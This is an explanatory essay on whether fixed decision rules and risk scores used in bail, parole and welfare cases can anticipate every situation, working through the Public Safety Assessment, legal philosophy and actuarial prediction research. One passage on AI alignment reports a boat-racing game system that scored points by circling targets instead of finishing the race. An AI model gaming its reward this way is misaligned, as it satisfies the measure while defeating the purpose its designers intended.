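# Can machine decision rules anticipate every situation in high-stakes case decisions?

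## How rules and scores are used to decide individual cases

Courts, parole boards and welfare agencies make case decisions, which determine what happens to one person. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether someone awaiting trial goes home or stays in jail, and on what conditions. At sentencing, a judge sets the punishment. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence in the community, and a care agency sets how many hours of paid help a disabled person gets each week. Mistakes can harm the person or others. Someone detained needlessly can lose their job, and someone released may go on to hurt another person.

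Officials use decision rules to help them make large numbers of these decisions. A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision or a recommendation. Legislators and administrators write some of these rules by hand. Statisticians derive others from past cases, usually as risk scores. A risk score is a number or category that estimates the likelihood of an event, such as a missed court date, for people with the same recorded facts. The builders of both kinds finish their work before the new cases arrive. People who study these tools disagree about how much harm follows when a case arises that the builders did not foresee, and about who or what can catch such cases.

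Rules carry different amounts of authority. Often a rule only advises. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges from a 2013 drive-by shooting and was sentenced to at least six years in prison, after the court had seen scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated him high risk on every dimension. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge to the use of the scores in 2016, partly because the score was one piece of information among many, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*. A rule can also set a default, an outcome that follows unless the official has a reason to depart from it. Kentucky, which adopted a new bail score in 2013, paired it with a statutory presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants go free without posting money. Sometimes the rule's output is the decision. If an agency's formula turns a questionnaire into 32 hours of home care a week and no caseworker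 can change the figure, the person's only recourse is an appeal.

Where a person does have that power, a decision that departs from the recommendation of a rule or score is called an override. Human Rights Watch found that judges in Santa Cruz County, California, overrode 16% of a tool's "detain" recommendations and 53% of its "release" recommendations. The judges leaned toward detention, but these rates don't show whether they knew something the tool did not.

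### The Public Safety Assessment

*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of bail scoring in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that more than ten million Americans a year are booked into jail and must then face a judge, usually within 24 to 36 hours. Judges differ widely in what they consider, so two people with similar records can leave the same courthouse on different terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), created in 2013 by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is meant to make these decisions more consistent. Arnold Ventures publishes the whole scoring scheme, so anyone can calculate a score by hand, but the terms of use require court staff to use a computer to avoid errors.

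The PSA uses nine facts: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, pretrial hearings missed in the past two years, pretrial hearings missed before that, and any past sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison. Staff take all nine from criminal justice databases. Different subsets of these facts determine three results: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest before trial, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

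Police have just booked Tom Weller, an invented defendant aged 34, for shoplifting. Last year he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine. While that case was open, he missed one hearing, ten months ago, and the judge issued a warrant. He has no other record and no other pending charges. The points for failure to appear come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a scoring sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that helps courts use the assessment.

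| Recorded fact | Official points | Weller |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at arrest | No 0, yes 1 | 0 |
| Any prior conviction | No 0, yes 1 | 1 |
| Pretrial hearings missed in the past two years | None 0, one 2, two or more 4 | 2 |
| Pretrial hearings missed longer ago | No 0, yes 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 3 |

A conversion table then maps 0 points to a score of 1, 1 point to 2, 2 points to 3, 3 or 4 points to 4, 5 or 6 points to 5, and 7 points to 6. Three and four points share a score because the developers saw no discernible difference in how often the two groups missed court. Weller scores 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets one point for the misdemeanor and one for the missed hearing, and 2 points out of a possible 13 convert to a score of 2. His violence total is 1, below the 4 needed for a flag.

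Each county draws up a release conditions matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation. The matrix is a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* assigns Weller's two scores to Release Level 2, which means reminders of court dates and a check-in with county staff at least twice a month. Level 1 is release on his own recognizance, which means on his promise to come back.

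The grid deliberately has no box for detention. In the tool's early years, counties used a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced it with a grid that applies only once a judge has chosen release. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, also recommends that counties keep money bail off the grid and avoid coloring any boxes orange or red, since most people with high scores succeed on release too. Multnomah County goes further than the guidance. Its judges use the scores only to set the level of monitoring, and the county leaves the violence flag out of their reports because it has proved unreliable elsewhere.

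The judge receives a short report. A specimen from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026), lists the answer on each factor, then a failure-to-appear score of 2, a new-arrest score of 3, no violence flag, and "Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive" as the presumptive condition. A note equates the first score with a 90% likelihood of appearing. The specimen defendant has a misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence to incarceration, which add 1 point for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest, and these points convert correctly to the reported scores.

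The judge can depart from the presumptive level. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, tells judges to consider the charge, information from the lawyers and any victims, and the defendant's work, housing and family. It also asks counties to limit the kinds of situations that justify an exception, because otherwise exceptions "may overshadow the rule". The PSA therefore falls somewhere between advice and a default, depending on the county.

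### Where the points come from

People write some rules directly, based on statute, policy or professional experience. Examples include Boone County's grid and laws that bar parole before a prisoner has served a fixed share of the sentence.

The PSA's points came out of a regression. The technique here, logistic regression, fits an equation to past cases:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the event, each x is a recorded fact, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. Raising e to the power b gives the fact's odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) into 2 to 4 (a 33% chance). The researcher Christopher Lowenkamp told Stanford Law School (2019) that the PSA's weights are based on such odds ratios, which the developers rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in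 new places. Adding these weights as points only approximates the facts' combined effect, because odds ratios multiply. Two facts with ratios of 2 and 4 together raise the odds eightfold, but their points add up to 6. The total will usually still put people in about the right order.

Machine-learned models leave more to the computer. A random forest builds hundreds of decision trees and pools their answers. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that the algorithm picks because they sort past cases well. Such a model can find combinations of facts that no analyst specified, but nobody can redo its calculation by hand. Courts hardly use these models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal justice and could identify only one in use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most deployed instruments appear to be older,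 simpler statistical tools. Studies that try to reconstruct COMPAS, whose maker discloses little about how it works, suggest that even it is much like a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that machine-learned models are rare because risk tools use only a handful of facts, which leaves a complex model little to find, and because the models' opacity may put courts off.

### How a case escapes a rule

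Sometimes a case comes up that nobody who wrote the rule thought of. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) supplements its definitions with many questions and answers, each of which closes a gap in a definition. For example, a 20-day sentence served over ten weekends counts as 14 days or more, and missing one hearing that covered two cases counts as two failures. The manual still leaves gaps, since it has instructions for a conviction in another state but none for a conviction in another country. A county can add its own instructions, but some legal theorists hold that such a list never ends.

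In other cases the designers knew that a fact could matter and still excluded it. Suppose Weller missed his hearing because he was in the hospital. The manual addresses this situation. Staff still count the missed date because they may not use anything a defendant tells them, though someone can bring the explanation to the judge's attention. If he had been in jail that day, and this was confirmed, the date would not count. Without the missed hearing, Weller has 1 point, his failure-to-appear score drops from 4 to 2, and Boone County's grid moves him to Level 1. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 83.2% of New Mexico felony defendants with a score of 2 appeared in court, compared with 63.3% of those with a score of 4.

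The restriction lets Multnomah County staff use the PSA to score every adult booked into the jail. The county's previous tool required an interview, and staff could not interview everyone in time for the hearing. But the restriction's drawbacks extend beyond predicting missed hearings. The PSA considers whether a charge counts as violent, but not how serious it is otherwise. Under the official points, a 19-year-old with no record who faces a murder charge scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest, with a violence total of 3, one point short of the flag.

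Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the general point in symbols. A tool predicts from recorded characteristics, X. A judge predicts from X, unrecorded information, U, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, ε, such as the judge's fatigue or uninformative aspects of a defendant's manner. Weller's hospital stay is part of U. A judge who is exposed to U is also exposed to ε, which can make predictions worse.

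A rule can also fail to anticipate a case because laws or conditions have changed since it was written. Suppose a legislature reduces an offense from a misdemeanor to an infraction, a minor breach that typically brings only a fine. Under the manual, an old conviction for it still counts as a misdemeanor, because the date of conviction governs, while a new infraction does not count as a conviction at all. Two people with otherwise clean records, one convicted before the change and one caught doing the same thing after it, would therefore have different points. Or suppose a county starts to send text reminders of court dates. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites research in which reminders of various kinds improved appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50%, so hearings missed before the reminders began may mean less than they did. Counties can change their grids in response, but Advancing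 Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids any change to the factors or their points and recommends a fresh validation every few years. Data are needed to show how far scores drift in practice.

### Measuring a score

Researchers usually report how well a score works as a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the score ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with ties counting half. Suppose a court releases five people. Two miss court, with scores of 5 and 2, and three appear, with scores of 1, 2 and 4. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who appeared gives six pairs. The person with a 5 outranks all three who appeared, which adds 3 to the count. The person with a 2 outranks the 1, ties with the 2 and falls below the 4, which adds 1.5. The AUC is 4.5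 out of 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The PSA's AUC for predicting failure to appear was 0.713 in New Mexico and 0.633 in Multnomah County. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.633 "acceptable", but under the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues adopt, values from 0.56 to 0.63 are poor.

AUC depends only on how people are ranked, so it could stay the same even if everyone's risk doubled. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the event then happens. Suppose a report gives people with a score of 2 a 90% chance of appearing, and the court releases 200 of them. If 180 appear, the prediction is calibrated at that score. If 166 appear, it is seven percentage points too high. These numbers are realistic, since Montana's printed figure for a score of 2 is 90% and New Mexico's observed rate is 83.2%. The difference doesn't show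 that Montana's figure is wrong for Montana, but it does show that a score has no fixed probability. Weller's score of 4 went with a 63% appearance rate in New Mexico and about 65% in Multnomah County, while Boone County's printed figure is 71%. A county that adopts the PSA will not know its own rates until it has used the tool for a while. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report any measure of calibration.

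Judges can also misread a well-calibrated score. The federal pretrial tool sorts people into five risk levels. Fewer than 20% of people at the highest level receive a new charge before trial, according to research described by The Appeal, but a judge might assume that level means a risk of 80% or more.

Both measures need outcomes, and outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge detains 40 of 100 people with the same score and releases the other 60, of whom 12 miss court. The recorded rate is 20%. If the judge picked well and 20 of the 40 detained people would also have missed court, the true rate would be 32%, but no data set would include those 20. If the judge picked at random, 20% would be about right, and if the judge detained the more reliable people, it would be too high.

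The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million case records but could use only about half, because in the others the court had detained the person or the data were incomplete, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports. The New Mexico researchers likewise excluded defendants who stayed in custody throughout their cases, since a detained person cannot miss a hearing. The rates and AUCs above therefore describe only people whom judges were willing to release.

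## The view that no set of rules can cover every case

The view that no set of rules can cover every case goes back at least to Plato's *Statesman*, a dialogue about government. In it, a visitor argues that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone at once, because people and their actions differ and human affairs are always changing. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues cite the passage in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) when they argue that a machine should not decide guilt on its own.

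Later writers reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The reasons matter because careful drafting can close some gaps and cannot close others.

### Equity

Aristotle gave the argument its best-known form in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. All law is general, Aristotle writes, but on some matters no general statement is correct. Lawmakers therefore settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human conduct, which no general statement can fully fit, and not to the law or the lawmaker. When a law gives the wrong answer, a decision-maker should correct it by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present, and would have put into the law if he had known of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the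 shape of the stone.

Aristotle concedes a lot to rules here. He holds that a law that errs in rare cases is still correct, and that the lawmaker's probable intention limits what a judge may do in the name of equity. That intention can also be an awkward test to apply. The PSA manual anticipates absences like Tom Weller's hospital stay and still has staff count them, yet a judge who hears the explanation and discounts the missed hearing is also using the PSA as intended.

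### Open texture

Aristotle mostly has in mind a law whose words clearly apply and give a bad result. Sometimes it is unclear whether the words apply at all, a problem the philosopher Friedrich Waismann discussed in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Suppose chemists define gold by a list of tests, and someone then finds a substance that passes every test but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition does not settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody had this possibility in mind. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. Setting a minimum number of grains makes a vague word such as "heap" precise, but nobody can rule out in advance every unexpected case that might make it unclear whether a precise word applies.

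The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought every legal rule has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, and gave two reasons why drafters cannot get rid of the penumbra. They don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and as a result they haven't fully decided what they want. For example, nobody weighs the quiet of the park against the child's pleasure until someone turns up with the toy car.

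Hart's second reason is a problem even for a rule applied with perfect information. Suppose a bail law requires judges to make sure defendants return to court, and a judge learns that detaining one defendant would separate her from a week-old baby. If the legislature never considered how much a court appearance is worth in such a case, more facts about her chance of returning won't help much, because someone still has to decide whether securing her appearance justifies the separation.

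Still, Hart thought the core of clear cases was large, and he argued against skeptics who held that rules settle nothing. Most defendants with two recent missed hearings and a pending charge are probably core cases for a failure-to-appear score.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, answered Hart in 1958 with another example about a park, where some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so any doubt about whether the rule applies has to come from the rule's purpose. Frederick Schauer described the general problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule applies to a category that usually fits its purpose, but the fit is never exact. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban is overinclusive because it covers a guide dog that lies quietly under the table, and underinclusive because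 it doesn't cover a customer's pet bear. The PSA has both faults. It counts Weller's day in the hospital as a failure, and its failure-to-appear score leaves out a murder charge.

Schauer accepts nearly everything this view holds about gaps but is much more favorable to rules. He did not conclude that officials should ignore rules that fit badly. If officials may set a rule aside whenever it departs from its purpose, only the purpose guides their decisions, and the rule might as well not exist. Following a rule means accepting some results that don't serve its purpose. A society might choose to do so because it wants predictable decisions or doesn't trust the people who would otherwise make them.

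### The qualification problem

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to write down common sense. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of conditions grows, anyone can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

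His remedy was to stop listing. In the notation that he later used, the rule that birds fly becomes:

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts force it to conclude otherwise. Told that Tweety is a bird, it infers that Tweety flies. Told that Tweety is also a penguin, and that penguins are abnormal in this respect, it withdraws the inference. The same form suits bail:

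missed hearing(x) and not abnormal(x) → likely to miss another(x)

With this rule, nobody has to list every innocent reason for missing court. But the program still has to receive the fact that makes a case abnormal and treat that fact as important. Weller's hospital stay is not in any criminal justice database, so a program that received only the PSA's inputs would treat the missed hearing as normal. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg case" for a case in which a rare fact like this makes the rule's answer plainly wrong.

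McCarthy's problem is therefore partly one of wording and partly one of information. His notation deals with much of the wording problem, but only a new source of facts can supply the missing information.

### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, who studies computing and law, makes a moral version of this argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). People who want human judgment alongside algorithms often assume that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier cases. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

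A score cannot cover every case. The four facts behind the PSA's failure-to-appear score can combine in 24 ways, so every defendant in the country falls into one of 24 groups. A model that used a hundred facts would make the groups far smaller, but each person's score would still depend on how others with similar facts had behaved.

People generalize too, though. A judge who forgives Weller's absence relies on the generalization that people who miss court because they are in the hospital usually meant to come. Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) argues that supposedly individual decisions also rest on generalizations. If Schauer is right, the contrast between individual and general treatment is less sharp than Binns needs. The objection does not defeat the weaker claim that a person can use a generalization the designers never provided for, about hospitals, newborn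 babies or anything else that comes up at the hearing.

Binns also sees two problems with individual justice. It can conflict with consistency, because a judge who responds to the details of each case will treat people with similar records differently. It can also be unequal if some people get more human attention than others. A defendant whose lawyer phones the hospital before the hearing has a better chance of individual justice than one whose lawyer has had five minutes with the file.

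### Gaps that nobody sees

Gaps in written rules look different to users than gaps in learned scores do. A staff member who finds a foreign conviction in a file will look for an instruction in the PSA manual, find none, and probably ask a supervisor. A missing instruction can therefore draw attention to an odd case.

A learned score gives no sign that a case is unlike those its builders had, because its formula has a value for every input. In a made-up model, the log odds of missing court are 0.5 − 0.05 × age + 0.6 × recent missed hearings. For a 34-year-old with one missed hearing, the log odds are −0.6, or a probability of about 35%. If a clerk mistypes the birth year and the computer records an age of 134, the log odds are −5.6, and the model returns a probability of about 0.4% with no sign of an error. A decision tree does much the same, since it sorts every case into one of its final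 boxes, however unfamiliar the case. Programmers can add a check for impossible ages, but they have to think of it first.

Written rules have hidden gaps too. The words "no vehicles" give a park ranger no reason to hesitate over the memorial truck. A visible gap can also disappear when staff type a case into a form, even if people wrote the rule by hand and anyone can read it. If the form asks only whether the person has a prior conviction, and a staff member picks "no" for the person with the foreign record, the judge will see the same score as for someone with no convictions.

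### Stand-in targets

Learned scores can also go wrong in what they predict. A court concerned about public safety wants to know whether someone will commit a crime, but no database records every crime. Developers therefore use a stand-in, a recorded event that roughly tracks new crime, which is usually a new arrest, as in the PSA.

Arrests depend on how police work as well as on what people do. Suppose a court releases 100 people in each of two neighborhoods, and 20 in each commit a new offense. If police catch half the offenders in the neighborhood they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other, the recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. If a risk score built on these records used inputs that reflect neighborhood, it would rate people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky as people in the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the score's calibration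 against arrests would not reveal this error.

Researchers were able to measure the damage in one health care case. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists past health spending among the stand-ins that can produce discriminatory results, and cites a widely used tool linked to the company Optum that picked out too few Black patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in *Science* in 2019, compared the tool's scores with patients' actual illnesses. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the tool predicted costs and the health system spent less on Black patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The same check is much harder for rearrest, because nobody has a full record of who reoffended.

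*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that engineers give AI systems to contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties surely don't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Contracts leave things out because the parties can't imagine every event, because thinking and drafting cost money, or because no court could verify the fact in question. An AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior in training, has similar gaps. In one boat-racing video game, a system earned points by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

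Their list of reasons for gaps in contracts fits the PSA quite well. The PSA leaves out defendants' own explanations because staff can't verify them in time. Parties to a contract also leave some gaps deliberately. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, as counties do when they revalidate the score every few years. They may also leave a term for a court to fill in later, much as the PSA leaves the defendant's work, housing and family to the judge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. On this account, an incomplete score does the most harm where an agency has removed the people who would have filled its gaps.

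### What happens when people turn laws into code

Programmers have tested parts of this view by trying to write laws as software. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment on the speed limit, which looks like the easiest possible law to write as software. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the setup. The researchers paired speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius with a realistic set of speed limits, and gave computer science students at the US Military Academy two weeks to write programs that would issue mock tickets. They asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

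All 52 programmers worked alone, each writing a program to issue tickets for the same drive of about an hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Differences this large are easy to produce. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second, and the car spends 40 seconds at 67 miles per hour in a 65 zone. A program that tolerates an excess of 5 miles per hour issues no tickets, a program that treats an unbroken stretch of speeding as a single offense issues one ticket, and a program that treats each reading as an offense issues 40. The statute doesn't settle which is right, because its drafters had in mind a police officer with a speed gun, who catches a few drivers once each. Hills also pushed the car over the limit even when cruise control was set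 exactly at it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The experiment shows that a law everyone takes to be precise can still leave large choices to whoever writes the software, who may have no authority to make them. This is narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, that law resists code. None of the questions it raised was unforeseeable in Waismann's sense. A legislature could answer all of them in a short paragraph, and the researchers recommended an official specification and rigorous testing. Hartzog and colleagues add that officers adapt the law as cases arise, while programmers have to make every such decision beforehand.

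In 1986, an older project by Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London published a much longer law, the British Nationality Act 1981, as a logic program. A logic program is a set of statements of the form "A is true if B and C are true" from which a computer can draw conclusions. Much of the Act suits this form. For example, a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. Other provisions fit less easily. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of such a parent "unless the contrary is shown", so a program has to reach a conclusion that it may later need to withdraw, as in McCarthy's example of the penguin. The Act also requires adults who apply for citizenship to be of good character, but it does not define good character in terms of recorded facts, so someone has to judge it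 and enter the answer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the same division in Australia. It cites commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code and that provisions that call for judgment need a human decision-maker.

Prescriptive rules can fail too. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines the Italian law that turns votes into parliamentary seats. The text does not determine a single counting method, though one would expect the task to be pure arithmetic. On the data from the 2022 general election, competing readings elect different deputies, and the study traces every affected seat to a named person. Only one of the readings reproduces the official result, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of legal rules written as code. The same study describes a more hopeful technique. Researchers have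 language models encode European Union provisions several times, then use a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting given conditions, to find the cases on which the versions disagree. An agency could use this method to find ambiguities in a rule's text before adopting it, but the method cannot find a fact that every version leaves out.

### The Arkansas home-care formula

Arkansas pays for home visits to disabled people who might otherwise have to live in institutions. Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of help they should get. The state then switched to an algorithm that computed the hours from a questionnaire about abilities and health problems. The Markup (2020) reports that many people immediately lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting the old system's maximum of 56 hours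 a week.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In that case, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula. State officials pointed out that many people's hours had gone up, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. During the lawsuit, the recipients' lawyers discovered that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes.

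A story often told about the case is that the formula recorded an amputee as having no foot problems because the person had no foot. That would be a good example of a question written without such a person in mind, but the vendor's error is much better documented. It was an ordinary programming mistake that a careful test could have caught. According to the same Michigan page, Colorado's benefits system had more than 900 wrongly coded rules. Neither the vendor's error nor Colorado's shows that the correct rules were impossible to write.

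The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) explains that Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula's use because the state had adopted it without adequate public notice. He did not find that the formula was inaccurate. Within the week, legislators approved an emergency rule that would let the state use it again.

Arkansas does illustrate the danger of a gap that nobody can see and nobody may fill. The miscoded program gave each person a plausible number of hours, so the error came to light only through litigation. A nurse who saw that the number was too low could not simply change it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency also opposed a return to the old method, writing that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services,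 the agency had approved the new program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

A similar dispute is under way in Nebraska. Nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities lost funding for daily care after the state adopted an assessment tool from interRAI, the research network behind the method Arkansas used, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). A funding cut doesn't by itself show that an assessment is wrong, because a state can also set lower amounts for the same level of need.

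### When a gap is worth leaving

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow offers a way to think about incompleteness that is less alarming. In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), Kaplow compares a rule, whose content officials settle before people act, with a standard, whose content a judge settles afterwards. "Do not drive above 65" is a rule, and "do not drive too fast for the conditions" is a standard. A rule costs more to write. A standard costs more each time someone has to apply it or predict how a court will. The rule is therefore worth writing when

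n × s > F

where n is the number of cases that it will govern, s is the saving per case, and F is the extra cost of deciding in advance. If it costs a county $20,000 to work out how to score foreign convictions, and a settled answer saves $50 of staff time per case, the work pays for itself after 400 cases. A county that sees three a year should leave the question open.

By this reasoning, many gaps are sensible because filling them would cost more than it is worth. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how much detail the law should consider, since a rule can be complex and a judge applying a standard can look at only two facts. When a rule covers too much or too little, it is often because the rule is simple, and officials could add detail if the cases were common enough to justify the expense.

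Defenders of the incompleteness view can accept all of this and still object to learned scores. Kaplow's trade-off works if the rare case, once left out of the rule, reaches someone who will apply a standard to it. But a learned score produces a number for the rare case too, and a busy judge has no particular reason to trust that number less than the last one.

A harder objection is that a gap in a rule doesn't show that a person would fill it well. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates heard from both the prosecution and the defense, so they could learn things the records left out. For each magistrate, the researchers found all the simple decision trees that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one. They then looked for rulings that all of those trees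 got wrong.

These unexplained rulings made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to a data error, to charges outside the county that the data set lacked, or to details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data had no field for. This is good evidence that unrecorded information exists and changes decisions. But most of the time, the magistrates acted much like a formula. Once the researchers had set the unexplained rulings aside, small decision trees could account for at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

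The magistrates also decided as if they were following different formulas. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. In a test on matched cases, magistrates agreed with their own decisions in similar cases 76% of the time, but with one another's only about 55% of the time. A defendant in Harris County therefore isn't subject to a single rigid rule, but the outcome depends heavily on which magistrate is sitting. The study didn't compare decisions with what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether the magistrates were right when they departed from their usual patterns.

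## The view that a rule need only be right more often than a person

Since the 1920s, a school of psychologists and statisticians has argued that the most important question is whether people are right when they depart from a rule. Its members accept that every rule has gaps, but they compare how often a rule and a person are right about the same cases and recommend whichever is right more often. On this view, a rule that misses some cases can still be the best choice available, because the person who would replace it misses cases too.

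### Parole tables and simple sums

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his age, the type of offense and whether he had held a job, gave one point for each fact in the man's favor, and used the total as the prediction. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

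*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess predicted success for any prisoner with ten points or more. Burgess compared the points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, who sorted prisoners into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases.

| | Right about men expected to succeed | Right about men expected to violate |
|---|---|---|
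| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points narrowly beat the better psychiatrist in the first column and only tied with the better one in the second. But a different psychiatrist was better in each column, and the points produced an answer for every man, including those the psychiatrists were unsure about.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons like this one in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Many of his colleagues thought such comparisons misguided. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, since he is certain either to reoffend or not. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind by saying that if every patient were unique, a doctor's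 experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Schauer's point about profiles is similar.

Meehl sided mostly with Hill, but he set strict terms for a fair contest. The question had to have a short list of possible answers. The clinician and the formula had to work from the same data, which could be of any kind, including a clinician's impression of a patient if someone wrote it down. The contest compared only two ways of combining the data, in one's head or by a fixed procedure. Meehl concluded that, on those terms, the procedure was almost never worse and often better.

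*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a Pennsylvania parole study that gave interviewers an advantage Meehl's terms would have denied them. The interviewers met 1,035 prisoners in 1977 and 1978, read their files and rated their prospects. The parole board followed the interviewer in all but one of its 743 final decisions and granted parole in 84.7% of them. About a quarter of those paroled failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Their highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts (the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22.

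That is a weak prediction, as Dawes and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also covers only people who were paroled, so if the interviewers were right about the 15% they kept in prison, the follow-up could not show it. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody has offered any data to support this excuse. That is true, but the objection could still be correct.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes had already shown in 1979 that a formula can predict better than people even if its weights are not carefully chosen. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students, though that comparison covered only 23 students. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Putting those three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal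 weights reached 0.48. Dawes's paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also summarizes a study in which 80 people predicted students' first-year grades from ten facts. Their average correlation was 0.33. Equal weights reached 0.60, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

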